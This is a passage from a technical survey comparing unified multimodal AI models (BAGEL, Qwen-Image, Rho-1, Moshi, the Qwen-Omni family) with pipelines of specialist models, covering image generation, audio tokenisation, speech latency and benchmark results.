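The most striking result is in the first row, where Transfusion matched Chameleon's image score with about a thirty-fourth of the computing. The last row is odd because both models handle text in the same way. A follow-up experiment with smaller models partly explains it. Adding Chameleon's stability measures to a text-only model raised its error in predicting text from 10.1 to 11.0, and adding image tokens as well raised it to 11.8. Adding diffusion to the text-only model raised the error only to 10.4.

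The comparison is between two complete recipes, so it can't isolate the effect of rounding. Chameleon's recipe includes the stability measures and lets each image token draw only on earlier ones. The tokenisers also date from 2024, well before Emu3.5's. The results are good evidence that learning images through diffusion took less compute at that time and scale, but weaker evidence that discrete tokens aren't worth pursuing.

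Mixing the two objectives also makes captions harder to learn. When an image comes before its caption in a training example, the model must learn the caption from a noisy version of the image. Limiting the noise in such examples raised a small model's caption score from 25.4 to 29.4.

### BAGEL: separate weights, shared attention

ByteDance's BAGEL solves that problem by storing three versions of each image, as Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*. The model uses noisy VAE vectors only to learn to generate images. Clean VAE vectors preserve the appearance of earlier images, and vectors from a separate understanding encoder preserve their meaning. When the model processes later text and images, it can use both clean versions but never the noisy one.

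BAGEL also has two complete sets of transformer weights, which its developers call experts. Both started as copies of the language model Qwen2.5. One handles text and the vectors for understanding images, while the other handles the VAE vectors. At every layer, each expert processes its own vectors, and then a single attention operation runs across the whole sequence. A patch that is still mostly noise can therefore use information from any word in the conversation. The model has 14 billion parameters, of which 7 billion are active for each token.

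To test the split, Deng and colleagues trained three versions of a smaller model. The first used the same weights for all data, the second duplicated part of each layer, and the third duplicated everything. All three used the same amount of computation per token, and full duplication gave the lowest error, especially on images. The researchers suggest that understanding and image generation require different changes to the weights. Full duplication also roughly doubles the number of parameters, which could explain some of the gain.

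BAGEL's abilities appeared in a fairly clear order during training. It reached 85% of its best score on understanding after 0.18 trillion tokens, on generation after 0.68 trillion, on ordinary editing after 2.64 trillion and on edits that require reasoning after 3.61 trillion. In one edit of the last kind, the user supplies a picture of a statue and asks the model to surround it with the national flower of the country that invented sushi. The model has to work out that the country is Japan and the flower is cherry blossom, then add the flowers without changing the statue. Removing the understanding encoder's vectors hardly affected ordinary edits but lowered scores by 16% on edits that require reasoning.

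Writing out its reasoning before generating an image raised BAGEL's score from 0.52 to 0.70 on a test of pictures that depend on world knowledge. GPT-4o scored 0.80. It isn't clear how much of BAGEL's gain depends on having one network. In several of the published examples, the reasoning ends in a longer, more explicit prompt, which a pipeline of separate models could also write.

Deng and colleagues preferred diffusion partly because they thought image tokens had produced worse pictures. Emu3.5 weakened that argument five months later. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, Chameleon had scored 0.39 and Transfusion 0.63. BAGEL scored 0.82, or 0.88 with rewritten prompts, and Emu3.5 scored 0.86. These models differ in size and training data, so the scores don't establish which method is better, but they show that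 a model built on discrete tokens can score about as well as one that uses diffusion.

### A language model that steers a separate generator

Training one transformer to do everything is expensive, and good language models and image generators already exist. Alibaba's Qwen-Image connects the two. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a 20-billion-parameter diffusion transformer that gets its instructions from Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that outputs text. The developers froze Qwen2.5-VL, keeping its weights unchanged while they trained the generator.

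If a user asks for a poster of a lighthouse, the software puts the request into a template instructing Qwen2.5-VL to describe the image's colours, shapes, text and layout. The model processes the request once, without writing the description. The software then passes the vectors from the model's final layer to the diffusion transformer, which uses them at every step as it turns noise into an image.

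To edit a picture, the software encodes it twice. Qwen2.5-VL provides vectors for what the picture shows, and a VAE provides vectors for how it looks. Changing a person's hair colour requires both, because the generator has to find the hair and leave the face unchanged. The successor keeps this arrangement but uses a frozen Qwen3-VL in place of Qwen2.5-VL, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026).

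Other systems integrate the parts more closely. *OmniGen2* (2025) presents a model that generates both text and images. It has separate parameters for each, and its diffusion transformer uses the language model's vectors. InternVL-U, which *G²TR* uses in its experiments, adds a diffusion head to an existing multimodal language model, with 4 billion parameters in total.

Deng and colleagues object that this kind of design creates a bottleneck. In many such systems, the language model condenses the whole conversation into a few vectors for the generator, as NExT-GPT does with its signal tokens, and details from a long exchange can easily get lost. The objection has less force against Qwen-Image, which passes on the final-layer vectors for the entire input. Deng and colleagues' own results are also mixed. On the world-knowledge test, MetaQuery-XL, which steers a diffusion model from a frozen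 Qwen2.5-VL, scored 0.55, slightly more than BAGEL scored without written reasoning.

### Does steering count as native generation?

Like NExT-GPT, Qwen-Image falls somewhere between a pipeline and native generation, because its generator is a separate network but receives vectors instead of a written request.

*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) gives some idea of how much information the language model's vectors can hold. The researchers gave Qwen-Image's language model a page of visual instructions and passed its vectors for the page to the generator. In one setting, the generator received only these vectors. In another, the language model also reasoned about the page in writing and the generator received the vectors for that text too, but it still attended mainly to the vectors for the page.

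However, the same experiments show that the two networks are loosely connected. Only vectors from the last layer worked, whereas the two experts in BAGEL exchange information at every layer. Information in Qwen-Image also flows one way. *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026), which studies the editing version, describes a single pass through the language model, after which the diffusion network works alone and the language model has no access to the picture as it forms.

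It seems best not to call Qwen-Image's pictures native, because its language model was not trained to generate images and a developer could replace the generator without changing any weights in the part that processes the prompt. Systems whose developers train both parts together are harder to classify. *G²TR* fairly describes InternVL-U as an alternative to training "a fully native" model from scratch. The label matters less to users than whether the picture reflects details from the conversation.

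A single network can generate several media without being a language model. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) is one model that generates images and up to 20 seconds of video with sound. It was trained with flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. It accepts text, images, video and audio, but the company lists no text among its outputs. FLUX 3 can animate a photograph, for example, but it isn't built to answer questions about the resulting video.

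### Rho-1: five requests to one network

*Rho-1* (2026), a 19-billion-parameter model from the AI company Reka, accepts and generates text, images and video. It can also output actions for robots. Unlike BAGEL, it didn't start from an existing language model. Reka released a research preview in October.

Its design resembles BAGEL's. An understanding stream processes text and finished images or videos, and a generation stream processes the image or video the model is making, which starts as noise. The streams share attention at every block. An output head at the end of the understanding stream predicts the next text token. Another at the end of the generation stream predicts how to get from the noisy version to a clean one, and a decoder then produces the pixels. The model takes eight denoising steps per image or video, compared with Transfusion's 250. Reka achieves this through distillation,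 which here means training a model to reach in a few steps a result that originally took many.

Reka published a session with five requests:

1. **Draw.** The user asks for a low aerial view of a red-and-white striped lighthouse on a rocky headland. Rho-1 writes some reasoning and a description of the shot, then generates the image.
2. **Box.** The user asks for a box around the lighthouse, and the model marks its position.
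3. **Animate.** The user wants a drone to fly slowly towards the lighthouse. The model generates a video that starts from the image in the first step.
4. **Edit.** The user asks for a heavy snowstorm, with the lighthouse, the house and the camera movement unchanged. The model generates a second video.
5. **Ask.** The user asks what changed between the videos. The model answers in text that the first shows a clear, sunny day and the second the same scene in snow.

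Everything stays in one key-value cache, which stores the results of earlier attention calculations so that the model needn't repeat them. When the user mentions "the lighthouse" in the fourth request, the generation stream can draw on the stored vectors for the first video as well as on the words. Reka says the session used no second model or outside tools. The drawback is that the cache grows with each new image or clip.

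Rho-1 also makes a small mistake in its reasoning before the last answer. It describes the first video as "clear, sunny, with falling snow", although the snow appears only in the second. The final answer gets it right, but the mistake suggests that the model can confuse two videos even when both are in its context.

Reka argues that a pipeline adds a delay at every hand-off and that each specialist model receives only a narrow request instead of the full conversation. Both claims are plausible, but the demonstration doesn't test them. A pipeline could also pass the first image to a video generator and the finished video to an editing model. A proper test would give both systems the same long series of edits and count how often the house moves or the lighthouse's stripes change. Reka also shortened the waiting times in the replay, so it doesn't show the system's actual speed.

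Reka doesn't list audio among Rho-1's outputs. By the previous section's definition, Rho-1 therefore covers three of the four modalities and is not fully multimodal, though it is among the clearest examples of a unified model.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-4o

OpenAI has published far less about GPT-4o, whose image output reached users in 2025. The company has said that GPT-4o is a single network and that it generates images autoregressively, predicting each piece from those before it. OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL·E 3, used diffusion.

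One of the sample pictures OpenAI released with GPT-4o's image generation shows a whiteboard sketch leading from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion stage to pixels. If GPT-4o works this way, it is similar to Emu3.5, which has a diffusion decoder. But the picture was meant to show legible handwriting, and OpenAI hasn't presented it as a diagram of the system.

OpenAI has not described GPT-4o's tokeniser, the number of tokens it uses per image or its decoder. Deng and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as a benchmark for BAGEL, called its techniques undisclosed. The word "autoregressive" is little help in identifying the design, because it could describe either a model that predicts tokens from a codebook, as Chameleon does, or a language model that produces a series of vectors to steer a separate diffusion network.

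## How does one network hold a spoken conversation?

OpenAI has published no more about how GPT-4o handles speech than about how it handles images, so the best accounts of speech inside one model come from open systems. Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, models both sides of a conversation at once and can listen while it talks. Qwen2.5-Omni, from Alibaba, generates a text answer in one part of the model and the speech for it in another. Both need a way to turn sound into a manageable number of tokens.

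### Eleven bytes for 80 milliseconds

A neural audio codec does for sound what an image tokeniser does for pictures, also with an encoder, codebooks and a decoder. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, describe a codec called Mimi that cuts sound into frames of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 a second. It represents each frame with eight tokens from codebooks of 2,048 entries. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, a token carries at most 11 bits:

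- raw sound: 24,000 samples × 16 bits = 384,000 bits a second
- Mimi: 12.5 frames × 8 tokens × 11 bits = 1,100 bits a second

Mimi therefore compresses the raw recording from 384 kilobits per second to 1.1, a factor of about 350. Each frame of 1,920 samples becomes 88 bits, or 11 bytes.

A single codebook of 2,048 entries would be much too coarse for this. Residual quantisation uses several in a row, and each one encodes the error that the previous ones left. For an encoder output z, the steps are

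r₀ = z

kᵢ = the value of j that minimises ‖rᵢ₋₁ − eᵢⱼ‖

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ − the chosen entry

Here eᵢⱼ is entry j of codebook i, and rᵢ is the error that remains after i codebooks. In the example from the previous section, the encoder output (0.9, 0.2) became (1, 0), which leaves a residual of (−0.1, 0.2). Suppose a second codebook contains the entry (−0.1, 0.1). Adding it gives (0.9, 0.1), and the squared error falls from 0.05 to 0.01. A third codebook would approximate the remaining error, (0, 0.1). Eight codebooks with 16,384 vectors in total allow 2⁸⁸ combinations, far more than a single codebook could hold.

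A language model struggles to produce intelligible words if it is trained only on tokens that reproduce sound well. Défossez and colleagues therefore trained Mimi's first token to match the vectors of WavLM, an existing speech network whose vectors correlate with what people say. WavLM uses sound from both before and after each moment. The later sound isn't available in a live conversation, but Mimi needs WavLM only during training. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) describes the finished codec's first token as carrying meaning and the other seven as carrying acoustic detail.

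The change made the first token better at distinguishing speech sounds but made the audio worse. The same conflict between understanding and reconstruction occurs in image encoders. In a single chain, every later codebook has to encode what the first one missed. To fix this, the team took the codebook for meaning out of the chain. It now runs alongside a residual chain of seven codebooks, and the decoder receives the sum of both.

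### Moshi's seventeen tokens per frame

At eight tokens a frame, a second of speech takes 100 tokens, while the same words in writing take three or four. Five minutes of speech would take 30,000 steps, too many for a large network to process in real time. Moshi therefore divides the work between two transformers. The larger one, which Défossez and colleagues started from their own 7-billion-parameter text model, runs once per frame. *RetroThinker* (2026) describes how the large transformer predicts a text token and a small one then uses its output to predict the eight audio tokens. This reduces five minutes of speech to 3,750 steps for the large network.

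Each frame of the conversation has 17 tokens:

- one text token for what Moshi is saying
- eight audio tokens for Moshi's voice
- eight audio tokens for the user's side

During a call, Moshi generates the first nine tokens of each frame, and the software fills in the other eight from the microphone. Every frame has room for both speakers, so neither has to wait for the other to finish. A chatbot that stores a conversation as a single sequence of turns has no place for what a user says in the middle of its answer.

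Suppose Moshi is reading out the time of a morning train and the user says, "No, the evening one." The model receives the user's words while it is still talking, so the tokens it generates for the next frames can depend on them. To stop talking, Moshi generates tokens that decode into near-silence, as it does whenever it isn't speaking. The software therefore needs no separate component to detect an interruption or hand over the turn. Handling overlapping speech matters because it makes up 10 to 20% of speaking time in human conversation.

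Suitable training data are scarce, however, because most recordings mix the speakers into one track. Défossez and colleagues had 7 million hours of general audio but only about 2,000 hours of telephone calls with each speaker on a separate channel, plus 170 hours of conversations recorded for the purpose. They added more than 20,000 hours of synthetic dialogue, which their text model scripted and a speech generator voiced.

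Moshi's text stream holds the words that Moshi is speaking, each placed at the moment it begins. Moshi's developers call this stream an "inner monologue", though it contains no hidden reasoning. Speech needs fewer text tokens than there are frames, so about 65% of the English text stream is padding. Within each frame, the network generates the text token first and then the audio tokens based on it, which lets it use what it learned from written language. The developers rank this among the design choices that most improved the quality of Moshi's speech.

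The text stream leaves out the user's words because transcribing them live would be difficult and would again require a separate speech recogniser. The network receives the user's side of the conversation as audio, which includes tone of voice and background sounds such as a doorbell.

Changing only the relative timing of the text and audio streams can change what the network does, without a different architecture. If the text runs slightly ahead of the audio, the model becomes a text-to-speech system that reads supplied words aloud, and if the audio runs ahead, it becomes a transcriber.

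A model that can speak at any moment may still choose the wrong one. In a presentation on Moshi, Kyutai says the model can still reply too quickly, stay silent or miss the point.

### Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker and Talker

Alibaba separated writing the answer from speaking it, two jobs that Moshi combines. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that accepts text, images, audio and video and generates text and speech. Its Thinker, a language model with encoders for audio and images, writes the answer. Its Talker, a second transformer, turns the answer into speech tokens while the Thinker is still writing.

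To understand a video, the Thinker has to match sounds with the frames they belong to. Every token in the sequence therefore carries three position numbers, for time, height and width. The time number goes up by one every 40 milliseconds. If a cup hits the floor 3.2 seconds into a video, the frame and the sound of the crash both get time number 80, counted from the start of the clip. The software arranges the tokens in two-second blocks, with the pictures before the sound, so tokens for the same moment can be far apart in the sequence, but their shared time number still links them.

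The Talker receives both the internal vectors and the text tokens that the Thinker produces. The vectors carry information about tone and where the sentence is heading, which the Talker needs because it starts speaking before the text is complete. But they are a poor guide to pronunciation, because words with similar meanings have similar vectors even when they sound nothing alike. The vectors for "sofa" and "couch" might be nearly the same, so the Talker uses the text token to determine which word to say. Unlike Moshi, the Talker doesn't need training data that marks when each word begins.

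A diffusion transformer then converts the speech tokens into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and another network converts the spectrogram into a waveform. To allow streaming, the diffusion transformer works on small blocks of tokens. For each block, it can also use the two previous blocks and the next one. This extra context makes the voice sound better, but playback has to wait until the Talker has produced the next block.

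Whether this design counts as one network depends on the definition. Alibaba calls it a "cohesive single model" because the Talker shares the Thinker's vectors and full conversation history, and the two can be trained together. Joint training is also the main difference from Qwen-Image, where a frozen language model guides a separate image generator. *S³-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants on science, classes Qwen2.5-Omni's speech output as "aligned" and calls other models, such as Kimi-Audio, "native".

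### What the successors changed

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a faster way to turn text into sound. The Talker now uses several codebooks per frame, as Moshi does. It predicts the first token of each frame, and a small network of 80 million parameters predicts the rest. Because the tokens now carry more acoustic detail, Alibaba could replace the diffusion transformer with a light convolutional network. That network uses only earlier frames, so playback can begin with the first frame. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) uses Mimi, Kyutai's codec, to recreate the tokens that the Talker learns from.

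Another change brings the model a little closer to a pipeline. The Talker now receives the Thinker's text only as tokens, without their vectors. It still receives the vectors for sound and pictures, which it needs, for example, to keep a speaker's tone in a translation. Alibaba reasons that text tokens and their vectors carry practically the same information, which is in tension with its argument six months earlier that the vectors convey tone. The change also lets a safety filter or search tool alter the Thinker's text before the Talker speaks it, which used to be an advantage of pipelines.

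The next version, in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), deals with speech that drifts away from the text. Text and speech tokens arrive at different rates, and the mismatch had led to skipped words, wrong pronunciations and garbled numbers. The new Talker puts both kinds in one sequence and follows a rule at every point in the reply:

speech tokens so far / text tokens so far ≤ all speech tokens / all text tokens

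If a reply has 6 text tokens and 30 speech tokens, the limit is five speech tokens per text token. After two text tokens, the sequence can contain at most ten speech tokens, so the speech can't get ahead of the text. Because the limit is calculated for each reply, the rule works for languages that need more text tokens for the same amount of speech.

*Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) is the newest member of the family. Its Talker, including the rule above, comes from the larger version of Qwen3.5-Omni but has a new five-stage training process. The bigger changes are outside the Talker. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026) lists the longer context, better tool use, and software for real-time conversation.

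### How long until the first sound?

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o, it said the model responded in as little as 232 milliseconds and in 320 on average. Its earlier pipeline of three models had averaged 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, about 9 and 17 times as long. People take about 230 milliseconds to respond to each other, according to a study of ten languages that Défossez and colleagues cite.

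Alibaba reports a theoretical latency of 234 milliseconds for Qwen3-Omni when the server is handling only one request. That is made up of 72 milliseconds for processing the last piece of the user's speech, 88 for the Thinker's first token, 57 for the Talker's first token, 14 for the remaining codebooks and 3 for the decoder. With six requests at once, the latency rises to 1,172 milliseconds, mostly because the Thinker takes longer to start.

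*Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports an average wait of 702 milliseconds for the first sound when using the same model through Alibaba's cloud service, three times the theoretical figure. The extra time presumably includes network travel and work on Alibaba's servers.

| System | Latency | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Two people talking | 230 ms | Average over ten languages |
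| ChatGPT pipeline, GPT-3.5 | 2,800 ms | Average |
| ChatGPT pipeline, GPT-4 | 5,400 ms | Average |
| GPT-4o | 232 ms / 320 ms | Minimum / average |
| Moshi | 160 ms / 200 ms | Theoretical / in practice |
| Qwen3-Omni | 234 ms / 702 ms | Theoretical / average through the cloud |
| Qwen3.5-Omni, Flash | 235 ms | Theoretical |
| Qwen3.5-Omni, Plus | 435 ms | Theoretical |

Moshi's 160 milliseconds consist of one frame to collect the sound and one more because its acoustic tokens run a frame behind the token for meaning. The smaller version of Qwen3.5-Omni seems to have gained nothing on Qwen3-Omni, but it copes much better with heavy use. With eight requests at once, its latency is 352 milliseconds. (The two reports may not have used the same hardware.)

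These figures leave out part of the delay users experience, because many voice systems must first detect that the user has finished speaking. If the software waits for half a second of silence, a model with a latency of 234 milliseconds replies after 734 milliseconds, plus any network delay. A shorter wait makes the assistant seem quicker but more likely to interrupt someone who pauses to remember a name. Very low latency can even be a fault, as Moshi's premature replies show.

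After the first sound, the model has to generate speech at least as fast as it plays. Qwen3-Omni takes about 38 milliseconds to produce 80 milliseconds of speech, or about 53 when handling six requests at once, so the speech plays without gaps in both cases.

### Harder than reading aloud

A text-to-speech program reads a finished text, and nobody interrupts it. At this task, Qwen2.5-Omni already sounded close to human in March 2025. Listeners rated its four Chinese voices between 4.46 and 4.51 for naturalness, compared with 4.51 for a human recording. Alibaba says it tested speech mainly by having the model read texts aloud because it lacked suitable tests of anything else.

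When a listener says "right" during an explanation, the speaker should usually carry on, but should stop if the listener says "right, but I've already tried that". A detector that measures only volume would treat both as interruptions. Qwen3.5-Omni is the first model in its family to use the content of speech to detect whether the user wants to take over.

Alibaba went further on 30 November with Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, a separate voice model. *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the model places the user's speech and its own speaking state on one timeline, much as Moshi does, and jointly determines what to say and when. It can use the context to correct itself if it stops by mistake or cuts in too early. In Alibaba's tests, it took its turn in 99.2% of smooth handovers and kept talking through 96.9% of the listener's small signs of agreement.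 At that rate, a user who says "mm-hm" 30 times in a long call would interrupt it by accident about once.

Emotion is difficult for a similar reason. The right tone for "I see" depends on what the other person has just said and how they said it, not only on the words "I see". To give Moshi a range of tones, Kyutai recorded one actor in more than 70 speaking styles and generated training conversations in that voice. The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video* explains that users can change the volume, speed and emotion of the model's speech by asking. They can also supply a recording of a voice for the model to imitate, which could be used for fraud.

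### Why the same model rarely composes music

Audio tokens can represent music and sound effects, not just speech, so a speech model could in principle generate them. But developers optimise these systems for conversation. Mimi uses a single channel, so it can't produce stereo. It works at 24,000 samples a second, which can't represent frequencies above 12,000 hertz, although young people can hear up to about 20,000. Losing those frequencies affects speech little but cymbals a good deal. Mimi's first token also comes from a network trained on speech, and a written monologue doesn't help a model generate the notes of a melody or the slam of a door.

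Music and sound effects don't usually have to be generated instantly either, so developers can use methods that would be too slow for a conversation, such as a separate generator that takes 20 seconds to make a song. Défossez and colleagues point out that diffusion avoids the need for layers of audio tokens, but that the diffusion systems they discuss for music and general audio can't stream their output.

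The division may not last. In its Qwen2.5-Omni report, Alibaba listed music, images and video as future outputs. Unaccompanied singing was due to become available in Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live from 2 December.

### Does a model reason worse when people talk to it?

Alibaba tested this in 2025 by converting questions from written benchmarks into speech. It used only the questions suitable for reading aloud, about 90% of the total. Qwen2.5-Omni and an older audio model, Qwen2-Audio, received the questions as speech, while the text model Qwen2-7B received them as text. The table shows the scores in per cent.

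| Test | Qwen2-7B, written | Qwen2-Audio, spoken | Qwen2.5-Omni, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.3 | 33.2 | 65.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 53.3 | 15.6 | 41.7 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 82.3 | 18.4 | 85.4 |
| Math23K (word problems) | 92.3 | 23.0 | 87.1 |
| Math401 (arithmetic) | 75.5 | 20.4 | 62.2 |

The older audio model lost most of its ability in mathematics, while the newer one came close to the text model. On spoken GSM8K it even did better, but the comparison is uneven because Qwen2.5-Omni is based on a stronger text model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 91.6% on the written test. A fairer comparison is with Qwen2.5-Omni's own score on written GSM8K, 88.7%. Its spoken score is about three points lower, although the two sets of questions aren't quite the same.

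The experiment also covers only half of a spoken exchange, because the models answered in writing and had no time limit. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) argues that a proper test needs the same tasks in text and voice, multi-step reasoning and the time pressure of a live conversation. On its benchmark, which combines all three, reasoning deteriorates severely in voice systems.

Time pressure alone could explain much of this. Text models often do well on hard problems by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Qwen3-Omni's Thinker generates 75 tokens a second, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 13 seconds. At that speed, a voice model that must respond within a third of a second has time for only about 25 tokens.

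One remedy is to train a voice model to reach good answers with less visible reasoning. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *阿里发实时语音交互模型！毫秒级响应不降智，还能边听边打断* (2026), reports that Alibaba trained Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime this way by distilling a text model's reasoning into it. In May, a preview version scored 97.6% for speech reasoning in tests by Artificial Analysis, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. Without a matching text score, this result doesn't measure the gap between spoken and written performance, but it makes the poor results of 2025 an unreliable guide to current systems.

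Another remedy is to give the reasoning to a different model. Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, like OpenAI's GPT-Live, passes slow tasks to a background model and continues the conversation while that model works. The user can add a condition or cancel the task before the result arrives. A hard question may still take 13 seconds to answer.

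## Is one model for everything better than several specialists?

The main argument for a single network is that it can use the same knowledge to understand requests and to generate images. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a flower often given on Mother's Day. The system must work out that this probably means a carnation before drawing one, and a network that learned about customs, plants and pictures together should be able to do so. A single network also keeps the whole conversation in context, including earlier images, so a user who asks for "the same kitchen at night" should get the same kitchen.

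A developer who keeps the parts separate can improve the image generator without retraining the language model. Each network can also devote all its parameters to one job. Serving may be cheaper too. A server running BAGEL has to hold the weights for drawing pictures even if it receives only text questions. With separate models, an operator could run ten copies of the language model for every copy of the generator.

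Researchers can test both positions. If a unified model shares knowledge across tasks, it should be able to use what it learned from other modalities when it generates images. If modalities compete for capacity, adding one should make the model worse at the others.

### Can a model draw what it knows?

A model may fail to draw the carnation because it hasn't learned the custom, or because it has learned it but doesn't use it in the picture. It may also succeed only because it memorized a similar example in training. Niu and colleagues therefore made up tasks that were unlikely to appear in any training data.

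In the arithmetic tasks, a prompt might ask for 3 − 2 erasers, so the correct picture shows one eraser. The 300 prompts required one, two or three steps, and every answer was below seven so that models wouldn't fail just because they couldn't draw many objects. The other tasks used invented codes. If "A" stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, the model should draw a cat when asked for the animal "A". These 600 prompts came in pairs with the same rules but different answers, and a model got credit only if it got both right. A separate model captioned each picture and compared the caption with the correct answer.

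| Model | Arithmetic, one step | Arithmetic, three steps | Code, one step | Code, three steps | Average, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| BLIP3-o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| BAGEL | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| BAGEL with written reasoning | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
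| gpt-image-1 (OpenAI) | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| nano-banana (Google) | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The open models failed almost completely, except when BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before drawing. It then got 60% of the one-step arithmetic pictures right, so it could do the sums and draw the objects. When it skipped that step, its pictures rarely showed the right answer. Niu and colleagues conclude that the image-generating part of these models mostly matches keywords to pictures.

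Strict marking probably explains some of the zeros, because a picture with a stray letter or a second kind of object counted as an error. A model that picked one of the two objects at random would get about a quarter of the pairs right, so a score of zero suggests that the models were drawing something else, perhaps both objects or the symbols themselves. The same marking applied to BAGEL with and without written reasoning, so strictness does not explain the gap between its two scores.

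The team then tried to teach BAGEL to go straight from prompt to picture, without writing out its reasoning. BAGEL first solved problems with written reasoning and checked its own pictures. The team kept 5,000 good examples for each level of difficulty, deleted the reasoning, and trained BAGEL on what remained. After training on one-step arithmetic alone, its score without written reasoning rose from 0.07 to 0.29 on one-step problems and from 0.04 to 0.16 on three-step problems.

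Codes were harder to learn. After three rounds of training on two-step codes alone, BAGEL couldn't solve them even with written reasoning. When it was trained on easy codes first and then on harder ones, it scored 0.64, 0.46 and 0.27 on one-, two- and three-step codes without written reasoning. The same model still did better with written reasoning, scoring 0.75, 0.65 and 0.50.

A further experiment tested whether models could use new facts learned from text to generate pictures. The researchers invented ten people, such as Kaelorix, a blond boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. They trained the models on 40 text-only questions and answers about each person and accepted a model only once it answered every question about that person correctly. They then asked for pictures, such as one of Kaelorix's favourite fruit. When requests started from a name, BAGEL scored 0.10 without written reasoning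 and 0.63 with it. When the prompt gave a person's attributes and asked for a portrait, written reasoning raised the score only from 0 to 0.15. Language models have a similar weakness in text, since learning that A is B often doesn't teach them that B is A.

Without written reasoning, BLIP3-o scored highest overall, with 0.16 against BAGEL's 0.06, although BAGEL is more tightly integrated. BLIP3-o uses a series of learned query vectors to collect information for its generator. When the researchers decoded these vectors for the fruit request, the middle ones pointed to Kaelorix's age and sex and the later ones to strawberries, which is somewhat like silent reasoning. But the scores suggest a test of only about 50 pictures, which would mean eight correct for BLIP3-o and three for BAGEL, too few to rank the designs. BAGEL's rise to 0.44 with written reasoning, or about 22 pictures, is much harder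 to attribute to chance.

These results weaken the case for unification. Putting language and images in one network didn't enable the models to draw answers they could give in text. The remedy was to have them write the answer down before drawing it, which a pipeline of separate models can also do.

### When a written request is enough

In the eraser example, a language model works out that 3 − 2 is 1 and sends "one eraser on a plain table" to a separate generator. That description is all the generator needs, because the user didn't ask for a particular colour, angle or lighting.

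Suppose instead that a woman uploads her portrait and asks for the same photograph with a blue jacket. The language model might describe her in 60 words, covering her age, her hair, the shape of her face and a small scar above one eyebrow. That is about 360 bytes of text, whereas an uncompressed 512 by 512 pixel photograph takes 786,432. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls text "a lossy compression of reality". The generator would draw a woman who fits the description, but many women fit it, and her friends wouldn't recognise the result. A longer description wouldn't help much, because English has no words for most of the small differences by which people recognise a face.

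Text can preserve some layouts, such as the position of a title on a poster if the language model writes down its coordinates. It probably can't preserve the arrangement of a cluttered kitchen.

Editing the portrait doesn't require a unified model, though, because a pipeline can send the original photograph to the editing model along with the instruction. A unified model can still lose the face if its image tokens are too coarse, as AnyGPT's would be at 52 bytes per picture. The result depends mainly on whether the part that draws the picture receives the details it has to preserve.

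### One network against a matched pipeline

A fair comparison would start both systems from the same model, train them on the same examples and give them the same photograph. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for edits that require reasoning, such as showing how a banana will look in two weeks. In one system, a single model wrote an explicit instruction and then generated the image. The other system was a pipeline in which a planner wrote the instruction and a second model carried it out. The second model also received the photograph and the user's original request, so it didn't have to rely on a description of the photograph.

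The single model scored 18.9% on RISEBench, a test of such edits, and the pipeline scored 16.7%. The test has 360 edits, so the single model got about 68 right and the pipeline about 60, a difference that could easily be chance. The single model did better on edits involving time, cause and space but worse on logical puzzles. On KRIS-Bench, another test, it scored 68.3 to the pipeline's 66.5 and led in all three categories.

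The single model's advantage is small, but it also required storing and running only one model, while the pipeline required two full ones. The result is some evidence for unification where understanding and drawing depend closely on each other. It also suggests that much of a pipeline's disadvantage disappears once the editing model has access to the original image.

### Do modalities compete for capacity?

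For models that accept many modalities and answer in text, the best evidence suggests that the modalities compete very little. Alibaba trained a text model, a vision model and an "omni" model, each with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, the omni model learned from the same text and visual data as the other two, with matched computing for each, plus audio and video with sound.

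The omni model scored higher than the text model on seven of 13 text tests, lower on five and the same on one. Its largest lead was on one programming test (74.0 against 69.7), and its largest deficit was on another (64.8 against 65.8). It beat the vision model on nine of 12 visual tests, including university-level questions about images (59.3 against 57.2), but did worse on everyday photographs (71.9 against 74.0). Alibaba found that adding other media did not measurably improve language, but says that adding text substantially improves vision and audio.

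Alibaba could afford the experiment at only one model size. The experiment also didn't test the effect of producing speech, which the Talker handles. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model must lose some of its ability in text to process audio and visual input. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* also describes the successor as matching Qwen models of similar scale in text and vision.

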